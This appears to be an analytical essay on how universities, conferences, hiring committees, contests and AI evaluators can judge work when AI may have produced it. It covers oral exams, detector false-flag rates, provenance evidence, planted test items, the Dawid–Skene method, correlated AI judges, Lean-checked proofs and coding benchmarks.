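Judges should score all the works before guessing the origin of any, because once they have guessed about one, they will be looking for AI in the next. If judges score again after learning the origin, others should score again without learning it, because second scores can shift for other reasons. Judges who want to look consistent may also stick to their first score, which would hide some of the bias.

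Published studies seem to have used only parts of this design. Nakano and colleagues collected ratings before and after revealing the origin, but they didn't ask readers to guess it, and the readers rated the author instead of the text. The admissions officers gave a quality score and a suspicion rating, which combines the guess with the confidence, but nobody then told them the origin. In the poetry experiment, readers rated the poems and then guessed their origin, but only other participants saw labels. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image lower after learning that AI had made it.

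Researchers can carry out all four steps because they know where the works came from. An examiner usually can't get past the second, because nobody can say for certain who wrote the essay.

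## How should evaluations of people change?

A finished essay rarely shows who wrote it, so a university that wants to know what a student can do needs other evidence. Staff can watch the student work, question them afterwards, ask for drafts or run the essay through a detector. The university can also allow AI and judge whatever the student hands in. All of these options have drawbacks, which affect some students more than others.

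### Supervised exams and open coursework

*The Sydney Assessment Framework* sorts the University of Sydney's assessments into two "lanes". Students do *secure* assessments in person and under supervision, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. They do *open* assessments without supervision, mainly to learn from the task and the feedback. Only the secure assessments are meant to show what a student has learned.

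Teachers at the University of Sydney aren't allowed to ban or restrict AI in open assessments, according to slides from the university. A ban that nobody can enforce mostly holds back the students who obey it. Curtin University similarly advises staff that they can't reliably detect or prohibit AI in unsupervised work, so they may restrict it only in supervised assessments. Curtin also switched off the AI detector in Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, from 1 January 2026.

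*Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), guidance from Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, gives universities three options. They can secure assessment across a whole degree, in every unit (a single course), or in some units as well as across the degree. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025) describes the whole-degree option as the most robust but complex to set up. The unit option requires at least one secure task in every unit.

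*Making AI work for students* (2026), published by England's university regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), presents research done with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching. The research draws on the views of more than 300 students and academic staff, according to Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), who work for the two organisations. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the regulator expects secure assessment, which will often mean testing without AI.

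One secure task, such as a supervised exam, protects a course's results only if students have to pass it. Suppose the exam counts for 30% of the mark and unsupervised coursework for 70%. A student who gets 75 for coursework written by AI and 20 in the exam has an overall mark of 58.5 (0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 20), which is a pass if the pass mark is 50. If the rules also require a pass in the exam, the same student fails.

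Good supervision could restore most of what a mark used to show. Before AI arrived, 67% of the top marks in the invented class of 1,000 went to students who had mastered the course. That fell to 20% once everyone used AI. A perfectly supervised exam would bring the figure back to 67%. Real exam halls are less secure, and Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) also covers the misuse of wearable technology.

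Exams also can't test some skills, such as sustained archival research, and they may understate the ability of students who write well but slowly. For those students, the time limit adds irrelevant difficulty, the opposite of the irrelevant easiness that AI creates. According to the Australian guidance quoted in Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*, timed, invigilated exams can be inequitable and "reduce assessment variety and authenticity".

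*The off-ramp*, an essay critical of the two lanes, argues that they will undo progress in inclusive education. Open assessments can suit students who struggle in an exam hall, but if only secure ones count as proof of learning, those students lose much of the benefit. I think this is right about a university that simply replaces its essays with timed exams, but secure assessments don't have to be timed. Sydney recognises 13 types of secure assessment, and a student could write an essay over several supervised afternoons.

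### Oral exams

An examiner who talks to a student can ask for the reasoning behind a claim. A student who submitted an AI-written essay on the First World War may be able to repeat its thesis but not say what evidence would count against it. Some of the medical residents Jarrel de Matas judged showed a similar gap between their written case reports and their presentations.

The student and examiner should be in the same room for an oral exam. In April 2025, the University of Sydney was already showing its staff how AI could assist students in online oral exams.

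A single conversation covers only a small part of what a student knows, and examiners differ in severity and taste. If one examiner's mark has a reliability of 0.5, about the figure Cortes and Lawrence estimated for a NeurIPS reviewer, then the average of *k* independent marks has a reliability of

0.5*k* / (1 + 0.5(*k* − 1))

This gives a reliability of 0.67 for two examiners and 0.80 for four. But two examiners in the same room hear the same answers to the same questions, so their marks aren't independent. Averaging their marks evens out differences in severity but not the luck of which questions came up. Two separate ten-minute interviews on different topics, with one examiner each, may well be more reliable than one 20-minute interview with both examiners present. They also take half the staff time.

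Staff time is the biggest obstacle. Interviewing 300 students for 20 minutes each takes 100 staff hours with one examiner and 200 with two, not counting time to book rooms and write up the results. A faster option is to question a random fifth of the class about each essay, which takes 20 hours per essay with one examiner. A student who submits AI work for four essays then has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of at least one interview. Random selection also avoids singling out students whose style happens to make a marker suspicious. But it provides no evidence about students who are never picked, so it works better as a deterrent than as a way to certify marks.

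Oral exams favour confident, fluent speakers. A student who stammers, panics or is working in a second language may know the material and still do badly. Universities can mark written exams without names, but an oral examiner sees and hears the candidate. Asking everyone the same opening questions and recording the conversation would help, and so would offering a supervised written exam to students who need one.

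The usefulness of an oral exam also depends on what the course is supposed to teach. A student who let AI write the essay and then studied it closely may answer every question well. That student has learned some history if it was a history essay, but the exam hasn't shown whether they can write, which is what a writing course needs to test.

### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

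Academic conferences have begun to test authors' understanding too. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted five experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee expects more submissions than it can properly discuss, many of them mediocre. It also worries about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

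| Rule | The committee's reasons |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions | The committee needs time for a meaningful discussion of the papers |
| Authors give their names | They should stand behind their work, and the committee can find reviewers without conflicts of interest more easily |
| The organisers post every submission publicly | Authors should send finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
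| An author explains the paper in a video | The committee wants to know that the authors understand the result and can present it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI | It can help with research, writing and checking proofs, but reviewers must still judge the work themselves |

The STOC call for papers requires all authors to be human, and they are responsible for everything in the paper. They must disclose substantive use of AI, but not its use for copy-editing. In its explanation, the committee also suggests an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, even if it only says that the authors used no AI.

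The limit of five papers per author didn't keep submissions within the committee's forecast. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list has 1,665. The limit may have prevented some submissions, but it doesn't stop a thousand people from each submitting one AI-written paper.

The machine learning conference ICLR, where submissions tripled in a year to 60,000, has tried to deal with that problem by limiting how many papers each person can submit. According to ICLR, the limit is 20 for most people, but one for those who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. The lower limit will stop some careless newcomers from submitting more, but it will also occasionally stop a good newcomer who has two papers ready.

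STOC's video rule is the most interesting of the five because it requires direct evidence about the author. The video should be a talk of about 20 to 30 minutes that covers the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that at least one author must be visible and do the presenting. AI may help with the slides and editing but can't give the talk. The video must not add claims or supply a proof missing from the paper. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

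Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. If the committee's 99 members divided the 1,665 videos equally, each would need between five and a half and eight and a half hours to watch their share once, so many videos will probably get little attention. The committee expects the videos to be most useful when someone suspects that AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand. Watching only in those cases saves time, but reviewers can easily suspect the wrong people. The admissions officers in the study by Isley, Gaebler and Goel probably suspected AI use in about a third of the human essays they read.

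The instructions call the video supplementary material, but they also let a reviewer reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. This makes some sense for a conference, since people travel there to hear talks. But such a rejection is not evidence that the paper's theorem is wrong or unimportant.

A good video shows that one author can give a prepared talk on the result, but not who had the idea or what the other authors understand. It also doesn't test whether authors can answer questions, which was the committee's stated concern. A ten-minute call with a reviewer would test that better, though it would be harder to organise for 1,665 papers.

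The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), likes the rule that authors must give their names, but worries about some of the others. The limit on papers per author could hurt students whose adviser is on many papers. Judging the video could hurt non-native English speakers and add to unconscious bias. Naming authors lets reviewers hold them responsible, but it can also make reviewers kinder to famous ones. It also reverses a change STOC made in 2023, when it began hiding authors' names from reviewers.

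### Hiring on three papers

A university department choosing a new colleague has more at stake than a conference, and can spend more time on each candidate. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends a statement on hiring by a group of theory faculty. The statement asks departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. It also asks them to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands those works, for example with a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or a longer mathematical interview.

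The limit removes the reward for sheer numbers, which Fortnow thinks was a problem long before AI, but candidates who produce more papers still have an advantage. Suppose one in 20 AI-assisted papers is excellent, regardless of who submits it. A candidate with 5 papers has a 23% chance of having at least one excellent paper, and a candidate with 40 has an 87% chance. The committee sees three papers from each and can't tell that the second candidate made more attempts. Questioning the candidate is therefore the more important half of the proposal.

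Some institutions already judge applicants on a few papers. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes European hiring committees that ask every applicant for three papers, and German and Dutch funding agencies that also limit how many they consider. This only works if somebody reads the papers. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates had to upload a single paper, and he isn't sure it was always read.

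Other evidence about a candidate's contribution has become weaker. Theory papers list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. Fortnow expects authors to write AI disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge people. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated too, which makes them harder to rely on. A live interview avoids most of these problems, but like any oral exam, it puts nervous speakers at a disadvantage.

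The cut-off date creates another inequality. Someone who published 15 papers before July 2026 can submit all of them, while someone who started a doctorate that autumn can never submit more than three. This may be reasonable for a year or two, since older papers are better evidence of unaided work, but after that it increasingly favours people just for being older.

A chalk talk also tests whether a candidate understands a proof, which is a different skill from finding one, and departments used to hire mainly for finding proofs. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, wants hiring committees to say in this year's job adverts which activities they think will stay valuable as AI improves, and then to give those activities a lot of weight. Until a committee decides which activities it values, it can't say whether a candidate who brilliantly explains an AI system's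 theorem has passed.

### What a detector's flag is worth

The organizers of a contest with thousands of entrants can't interview them all, so they may want to use a program that flags AI text. How reliable a flag is depends on how often the detector is wrong and how common AI work is among the entries.

Suppose a contest receives 7,000 entries, and 140 of them (2%) are AI-made. A detector that catches 95% of AI entries and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will flag 133 AI entries and about 69 of the 6,860 human ones. About one in three flagged entrants is honest, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all entries correctly.

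| AI share of 7,000 entries | Human entries wrongly flagged | AI entries flagged | Human entries flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 133 | 69 | 66% |
| 2% | 5% | 133 | 343 | 28% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 133 | 7 | 95% |
| 20% | 1% | 1,330 | 56 | 96% |

The rate of false flags therefore matters a lot, and measuring a low rate takes many human texts. Pangram, the detector at the centre of the prize disputes, flagged none of the human passages in the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, and none of the 25 earlier winners of the Caine Prize. This is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human stories would still have a 78% chance of flagging none of the 25 winners. It would take about 300 human stories with no false flags to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

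The share of AI text that a detector catches also varies with the kind of text. In the same study, Pangram caught 97% of one kind of AI passage and 3% of another, so a contest can't treat the lack of a flag as proof that a person wrote the story.

Some critics say that detectors are biased against African, Caribbean and non-native writers, but Jessica argues in a statistics blog post, *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, that no solid evidence supports this for Pangram. A contest could check by running the detector on entries from before AI chatbots existed, if it has kept them and the writers agree, and counting the false flags for each region. This would show how often the detector wrongly flags the kind of writing the contest gets, which a test on news articles can't show.

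Even a low rate of false flags adds up for someone who is tested repeatedly. A student who hands in 40 honest essays over a degree, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. If the detector tends to flag the student's style, the errors aren't independent, and the same student may be flagged several times. A flag is a reason to investigate, perhaps by first asking a reader who is good at recognising AI text, but no one should lose a degree or a prize because of a flag alone.

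### Drafts, timestamps and camera files

If an entry is flagged as possible AI work, the organisers can ask the entrant how they made it. The Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine Prize both did this, and drafts helped to clear their winners. Such *provenance evidence* can also show that an entrant used AI, but each type has limits.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
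| Drafts | How the text changed and what the writer reconsidered | Where the ideas and sentences first came from |
| Timestamps | When each version was saved, and roughly how long the work took | What the writer was doing in between |
| Original camera files | What the camera recorded before any editing | Whether somebody staged the scene |
| A supervised sample | What the person can do in that session | Whether they made the earlier work |

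Drafts can greatly change the odds that a flagged entrant used AI. In the invented contest, 66% of the 202 flagged entries were AI work. If 80% of honest writers can produce convincing drafts but only 20% of people who submitted AI work can, then 33% of the flagged entrants with drafts used AI, compared with 89% of those without.

If the organisers disqualified every flagged entrant without drafts, they would remove 106 AI entries and 14 human-written ones. Another 34 AI entries would stay in, because the detector missed them or their authors had drafts. Fourteen innocent people is still a lot for a literary prize to accuse. Fewer would be accused if the rules told entrants in advance to keep their drafts, since more honest writers would then have them.

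Without the detector, missing drafts are much weaker evidence of AI use. If 2% of all entrants used AI, only about 8% of those without drafts did. Many writers overwrite the same file or work on paper, and Jamir Nazir said he dictates.

A contest can avoid some of this by asking every finalist for the same evidence. Checking 25 finalists takes much less time than checking 202 flagged entries, and the request isn't an accusation. Finalists would have to show private notes to strangers, though, and some may reasonably refuse.

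Photographs are easier to check than prose because what matters is usually whether the scene existed, and an original camera file is strong evidence that it did. For some art forms, organisers can ask for the object itself. In July 2026, a work that had won second prize in a calligraphy contest in Dongguan, in southern China, turned out to be AI-generated, as Li (2026) reports in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*. Viewers had noticed that its characters were unusually uniform and its punctuation marks identical. Asking for the sheet of paper would have let judges look for brush strokes.

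Bu Xiting, of the China Cultural Industry Association, told Li that contests should require declarations of authenticity and set up ways to report and review suspect entries. A declaration takes almost no effort and makes the rule clear to people who hadn't read it. But it is weak evidence that an entry is authentic, because someone prepared to break the rule can also sign a false declaration.

### Letting people use AI

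This checking is unnecessary if nobody minds who did the work. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a 2026 discussion on a researchers' mailing list, one contributor argues that AI use should make no difference to a review and that authors shouldn't have to acknowledge it. Reviewers might trust AI-assisted papers more, since AI helps authors produce machine-checked proofs in a reasonable time.

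The ACM, a society that publishes many computer science papers, no longer requires authors to disclose AI help with writing, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026). Authors must still disclose AI use in the research itself, such as in coding or data analysis, and they are responsible for every mistake, including the AI's.

Allowing AI solves the problem when the evaluation only needs to judge the work. A proof that a computer has checked is valid whoever found it, and a magazine that wants stories its readers will enjoy can pick the best ones. Japan's Hoshi award already accepts AI-assisted stories on roughly this basis.

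Allowing AI defeats the purpose of an evaluation that exists to find out about a person. A nursing school needs to know whether a student will notice a wrong dose, and a prize for new writers is meant to find someone who will write more books. If AI can do the whole task, the school learns only that its students have access to AI. Fortnow asks whether evaluations that allow AI would reward good prompting and access to the more expensive models.

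Some employers want to know how well a person works with AI, and an exam that allows AI can test this if the person still makes a difference. Suppose everyone in the class of 1,000 uses AI on a task hard enough that 60% of the students who have mastered the course get a top mark, compared with 10% of the others. Then 60% of the top marks go to students who have mastered the course, which is almost as good as before AI. The examiner can check the difficulty beforehand by giving the task to a current model. If the model gets a top mark by itself, the task is too easy. The examiner will have to repeat this check every year, because a task that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor. The university should provide the same model to everybody, so that students who can afford a better one don't have an advantage.

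Contests can also separate AI work from human work. Xia, a Beijing photographer, told Li that some international competitions now have a category for AI-generated images. Xia thinks such work shouldn't compete where the aim is to judge human craft. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes separate tracks for theory conferences, partly because papers done almost entirely by AI are becoming more common.

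Separate categories help honest people who use AI, since they no longer have to hide it or stay out. But the human category may carry more prestige, so some people will enter AI work there, and the organisers will still need to ask the winners in that category for their drafts.

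## How should evaluations of work and of AI systems change?

Drafts and interviews can show who wrote a proof, but not whether the proof is right or whether an AI system could produce another. Evaluating those claims requires better judgments, and the easiest improvement is to write down the claim before judging starts.

### Claim first, judges second

A developer who wants to claim that an AI system "matches experts" can usually find some panel or question that supports the claim. With prompted AI fiction, for instance, the winner depended on whether general or trained readers judged it. Even if a system is no better than the experts, a developer who runs five independent comparisons has a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95⁵). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal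 claims, which would cut that chance to about 2.5%. It also asks researchers to specify the people, tasks, setting and AI system their findings are meant to cover.

Once the claim is on paper, it is easier to see who should judge it and what they need.

| Claim | Suitable judges | What the judges need |
|---|---|---|
| Customers will enjoy these stories | Readers like the customers | Whole stories, read at an ordinary pace |
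| A patient leaflet is medically correct | Pharmacists or doctors | The clinical guidelines, and time to check every dose |
| Patients can understand the leaflet | Patients | The leaflet, then questions about what it told them to do |
| An experiment's result is right | Specialists who can run the code | Code, data and a record of every run |
| An AI system does the job as well as an ordinary expert | Experts who don't know the origin | Work by several experts, and the system's unselected attempts at the same tasks |

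The first three rows could all apply to the same AI system, which might pass one test and fail another. A single panel asked whether the work is "good" would combine these tests into one judgment.

Qualifications alone don't show that someone can judge. Goldfarb and colleagues give every candidate for their panels some already scored cases and some ambiguous ones, and look at how carefully the candidate reasons. When panel members still disagree after applying the written standards, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. This gives every case a label but can hide disagreement among competent people, so the panel members' original differing judgments should stay on record.

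### Mixing in items with a known answer

A calibration exercise shows how well judges perform when they are trying to get onto a panel, but they may perform differently late in a long session. Organisers can check this by mixing in items whose quality they already know, without telling the judges which ones they are. Exam boards in England do this when they check examiners against definitive marks, and the *BMJ* did something similar when it planted errors in manuscripts. Few evaluations of AI systems report such a test.

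Suppose a panel reviews 200 patient leaflets by an AI system and approves 180 of them, or 90%. The organisers have also mixed in 60 leaflets with a known fault and 60 that are known to be sound. The panel approves 42 of the faulty leaflets (70%) and 57 of the sound ones (95%). If a share *f* of the AI system's leaflets is faulty, the panel should approve this share of them:

0.95 × (1 − *f*) + 0.70 × *f*

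This comes to 0.90 when *f* is 0.2, so about 40 of the 200 leaflets are faulty. The panel approved 28 of those, along with 152 sound ones. Nearly one approved leaflet in six has a fault.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because the panel approves sound and faulty leaflets at such similar rates. The test of 60 items can't rule out that the panel approves 92% of sound leaflets, or 98%. The estimated share of the system's leaflets that are faulty would be 9% in the first case and 29% in the second. Reviewing 2,000 of the system's leaflets instead of 200 would not help much, since the weakness is in the panel. This panel can't certify the system's leaflets as sound. A panel that approved only 5% of the seeded faulty leaflets could come much closer. If it also approved 90% of the system's leaflets, the estimated faulty share would be just under 6%, and only about one approved leaflet in 300 would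 have a fault.

Evaluations should include some work already known to be good, because judges also reject good work. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source software projects review 296 code changes by AI agents. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. LeadDev reports that the researchers slipped in human-written changes they knew to be good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the maintainers accepted 70% of those and 35% of the AI changes. It would then be fair to conclude that the AI changes were accepted half as often as good human ones, not that 65% of them were bad.

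METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human developer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do.

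Seeded faults invented for a test may be more obvious than real ones, so it is better to use work that passed review once and later turned out to be wrong. Both the faulty and the sound items should include human and AI work, or judges may learn to reject whatever looks machine-made. A strong claim also requires many items, because a panel that catches all 20 seeded faults could still miss as many as 14% of such faults in the long run.

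### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In many fields there are no items with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often each judge is wrong from the judges' answers alone. Their method was meant for patient records, where the patient's true answer may be unavailable. Researchers have since used it on many kinds of labels, including those in *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of video clips of people who look bored, confused, engaged or frustrated.

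Say that judges A, B and C each decide whether ten works are sound or faulty.

| Works | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| 4–5 | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| 6–7 | Sound | Faulty | Sound |
| 8–9 | Sound | Sound | Faulty |
| 10 | Faulty | Sound | Sound |

To keep the arithmetic short, each judge has a single error rate here, and a work is as likely to be sound as faulty before anyone has looked at it. The method then goes as follows:

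1. Take the majority's answer on each work as the provisional truth.
2. Count how often each judge departs from it. A does so once in ten works, and B and C do so twice each.
3. Use these error rates to work out how likely each provisional answer is to be right. On work 10, B and C say "sound" and A says "faulty", so the odds that it is sound are (0.8/0.2) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) = 1.78, or a probability of 64%.
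4. Recalculate the error rates with these probabilities. Work 10 now counts as 0.64 of an error for A, and as 0.36 of an error for B and for C.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Stage | A's error rate | B's and C's error rates | Probability that work 10 is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
| After one round | 10.7% | 23.9% | 55% |
| After two rounds | 10.4% | 25.1% | 51% |
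| After three rounds | 9.9% | 25.6% | 48% |
| At the end | 5.3% | 27.6% | 28% |

The method eventually gives A's judgment more weight than the majority's. A agrees with B on seven works and with C on seven, while B and C agree with each other on only six. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the one who agrees most with the others is probably closest to the truth. Dawid and Skene call their procedure "slow but sure", and in this example it takes several rounds for the result to depart from the majority view.

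Ten works are far too few in practice, because a single verdict can change the result. If B had called work 6 sound, the method would put the chance that work 10 is sound at 76%. The full version also gives each judge separate rates for passing faulty work and failing sound work, and estimates how common each answer is. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the full version beats majority voting when the judges have different patterns of error.

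### When judges make the same mistake

All of this depends on the assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, one judge's answer does not make another's any more or less likely. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the key assumption. It fails when judges share a liking for fluent prose.

Suppose judges B and C both pass the same 20 fluent but faulty works out of 100 and get everything else right. Judge A isn't swayed by fluency and is wrong on 10 works, two of them among those 20. B and C then agree on all 100 works, while A disagrees with them on 26. The Dawid–Skene method therefore estimates that B and C are never wrong and that A is wrong 26% of the time. In fact, B and C are each wrong 20% of the time and A 10%. In 18 of the 26 works counted as A's errors, A correctly noticed a fault that B and C missed.

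Adding more judges with the same taste would make the method even more confident in the wrong answer. A standard formula shows how little such judges add. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority label of 100 people as the truth. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. No number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

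Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on one set of questions (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Human panels did better on the same measure, but their members' labels were not independent either. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

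More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but shared so many errors that together they provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one AI system looked significantly better than another when every vote was counted as separate evidence, but not when shared errors were taken into account.

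Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which can expose shared mistakes as well as measure accuracy. Items with deliberately planted faults can do the same for human panels. If two judges each miss 30% of the planted faults independently, about 9% of the faults will get past both. If 25% get past both, the judges tend to miss the same faults, and the organisers can check which ones. Replacing one judge with somebody from a different background would probably help more than adding a similar third judge.

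### Taking style out of the score

Evaluators can also try to remove differences in fluency by having an editor or an AI model rewrite every item in the same plain voice before judging, as Gemini did with the game theory problems. This hides some clues to origin and stops judges from rewarding a weak argument for its elegant sentences.

Rewriting can change the substance, though. An AI model asked to tidy up a text may fix a wrong sign in a proof, or turn "may reduce the risk" into "reduces the risk". If 20% of the human works and 10% of the AI works contain an error, and the rewriter fixes half of the human errors but none of the AI ones, the two will look equally reliable. If the rewriter is an AI model, the common style it imposes may also suit another model's text better than a person's notes. For poetry or advertising, rewriting removes much of what the judges assess.

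Organisers can measure some of this damage by planting faults in some items, putting those items through the same rewriting, and counting how many of the faults survive. A specialist can also compare a sample of the originals with the rewritten versions, while the main panel sees only the rewritten ones.

Judges can score correctness and presentation separately without changing the text. Separate scores also prevent good presentation from making up for errors, provided that nobody averages them afterwards. A report that scores 2 out of 10 for correctness and 9 for presentation averages 5.5, which beats a duller report that scores 6 and 4 and averages 5. One remedy is to set a minimum for correctness and compare presentation only among the works that reach it.

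A judge who scores content and presentation separately may still give a well-written paper generous marks for both, in which case using a different judge for each score would be safer. Splitting the mark into narrow questions may penalize a good answer that takes an approach the questions don't cover. Content and presentation also can't always be separated. For example, a leaflet that gives the right dose is still dangerous if most patients misread the sentence.

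### Checks that don't need an opinion

For some claims, a test can do part of the judge's job. If a program is supposed to sort a list, running it is better than asking ten engineers whether it looks right. But someone has to write the test, and it can be wrong in two ways. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes incomplete tests that accept wrong solutions, and overly specific tests that reject a correct solution because its error message is worded differently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the second kind is common because developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do.

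Experiments allow two checks. Rerunning the author's code on the same data shows whether the published numbers come from that code. Repeating the experiment shows whether the result holds, as when researchers carried out the human and AI ideas that reviewers had rated on paper. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences which found that only about half of published claims held up with new data, and only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original results.

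Mathematics has the strictest check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a popular language for writing such proofs, and mathematicians have used formal proof for famous results such as the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

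#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction. Evaluators have reason not to count related papers as separate successes, since one error led to all three withdrawals.

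About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. In a complete formal proof, the checker would reject any step that relied on a wrong sign, so readers don't have to depend on a referee to catch the error.

The checker confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement.

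A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If a theorem is about objects with two properties, the code might define those properties so that nothing can have both. The statement is then true only because no such objects exist, and the checker will accept it.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. One AI-generated formal proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. The code can also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. The manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, for example, comes with code for one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena has no reason to expect the remaining statements to fail a careful comparison.

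A proof checker also doesn't show whether anyone needed the theorem. It checks a proof of a famous conjecture the same way it checks a proof of a pointless variation on it, so mathematicians still have to choose which results deserve attention.

The number of problems attempted matters when judging the AI system, though not when judging any single proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That is extraordinary for unsolved problems, but somebody who saw only the manuscripts might think the model solved every problem it tried.

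### Would a maintainer merge it?

Code can pass every test and still be a nuisance to maintain. It may break the project's conventions, or fix a bug in one place and leave the same bug in another. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure whether maintainers would accept a change into their project. Cognition sells an AI coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

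More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work from their own projects into tests and grading criteria. A solution that fails any of the mandatory criteria scores zero, and the other criteria contribute to a weighted score. Under this minimum-standard approach, neat code can't compensate for a serious fault. The instructions are deliberately incomplete, so the AI system has to work out from the existing code what the maintainer would expect.

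When the new version of the benchmark came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Scores for the eight models that Cognition compared ranged from 43.9% to 54.6% on the previous version and from 17.7% to 45.5% on the new one. Models that score similarly under a looser standard can therefore score very differently under a stricter one. The score is a weighted total, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the changes.

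Like Epoch's employee standard, FrontierCode still relies on expert judgment. Its experts write down their grading criteria in advance, which makes the grading more consistent and lets other people dispute the criteria. But it would be worth asking maintainers to review a sample of the solutions directly, as METR did, to see whether they would accept the ones that score highly.

The maintainers' past decisions weren't a perfect answer key either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. During one audit, an AI agent found a security hole in the original code.

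### AI help for judges

An AI assistant could help judges, who miss a lot, but it makes mistakes too. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), researchers who graded engineering work with one found it good at catching small errors that they might have overlooked. Humans made 7.5% of the grading mistakes in the study, some of which had survived a meeting held to agree on the marks, but the AI grader made more. Its simple oversights, such as missing a minus sign, accounted for 22.7% of the mistakes, and another 13.2% arose when students used valid methods that the marking questions didn't cover.

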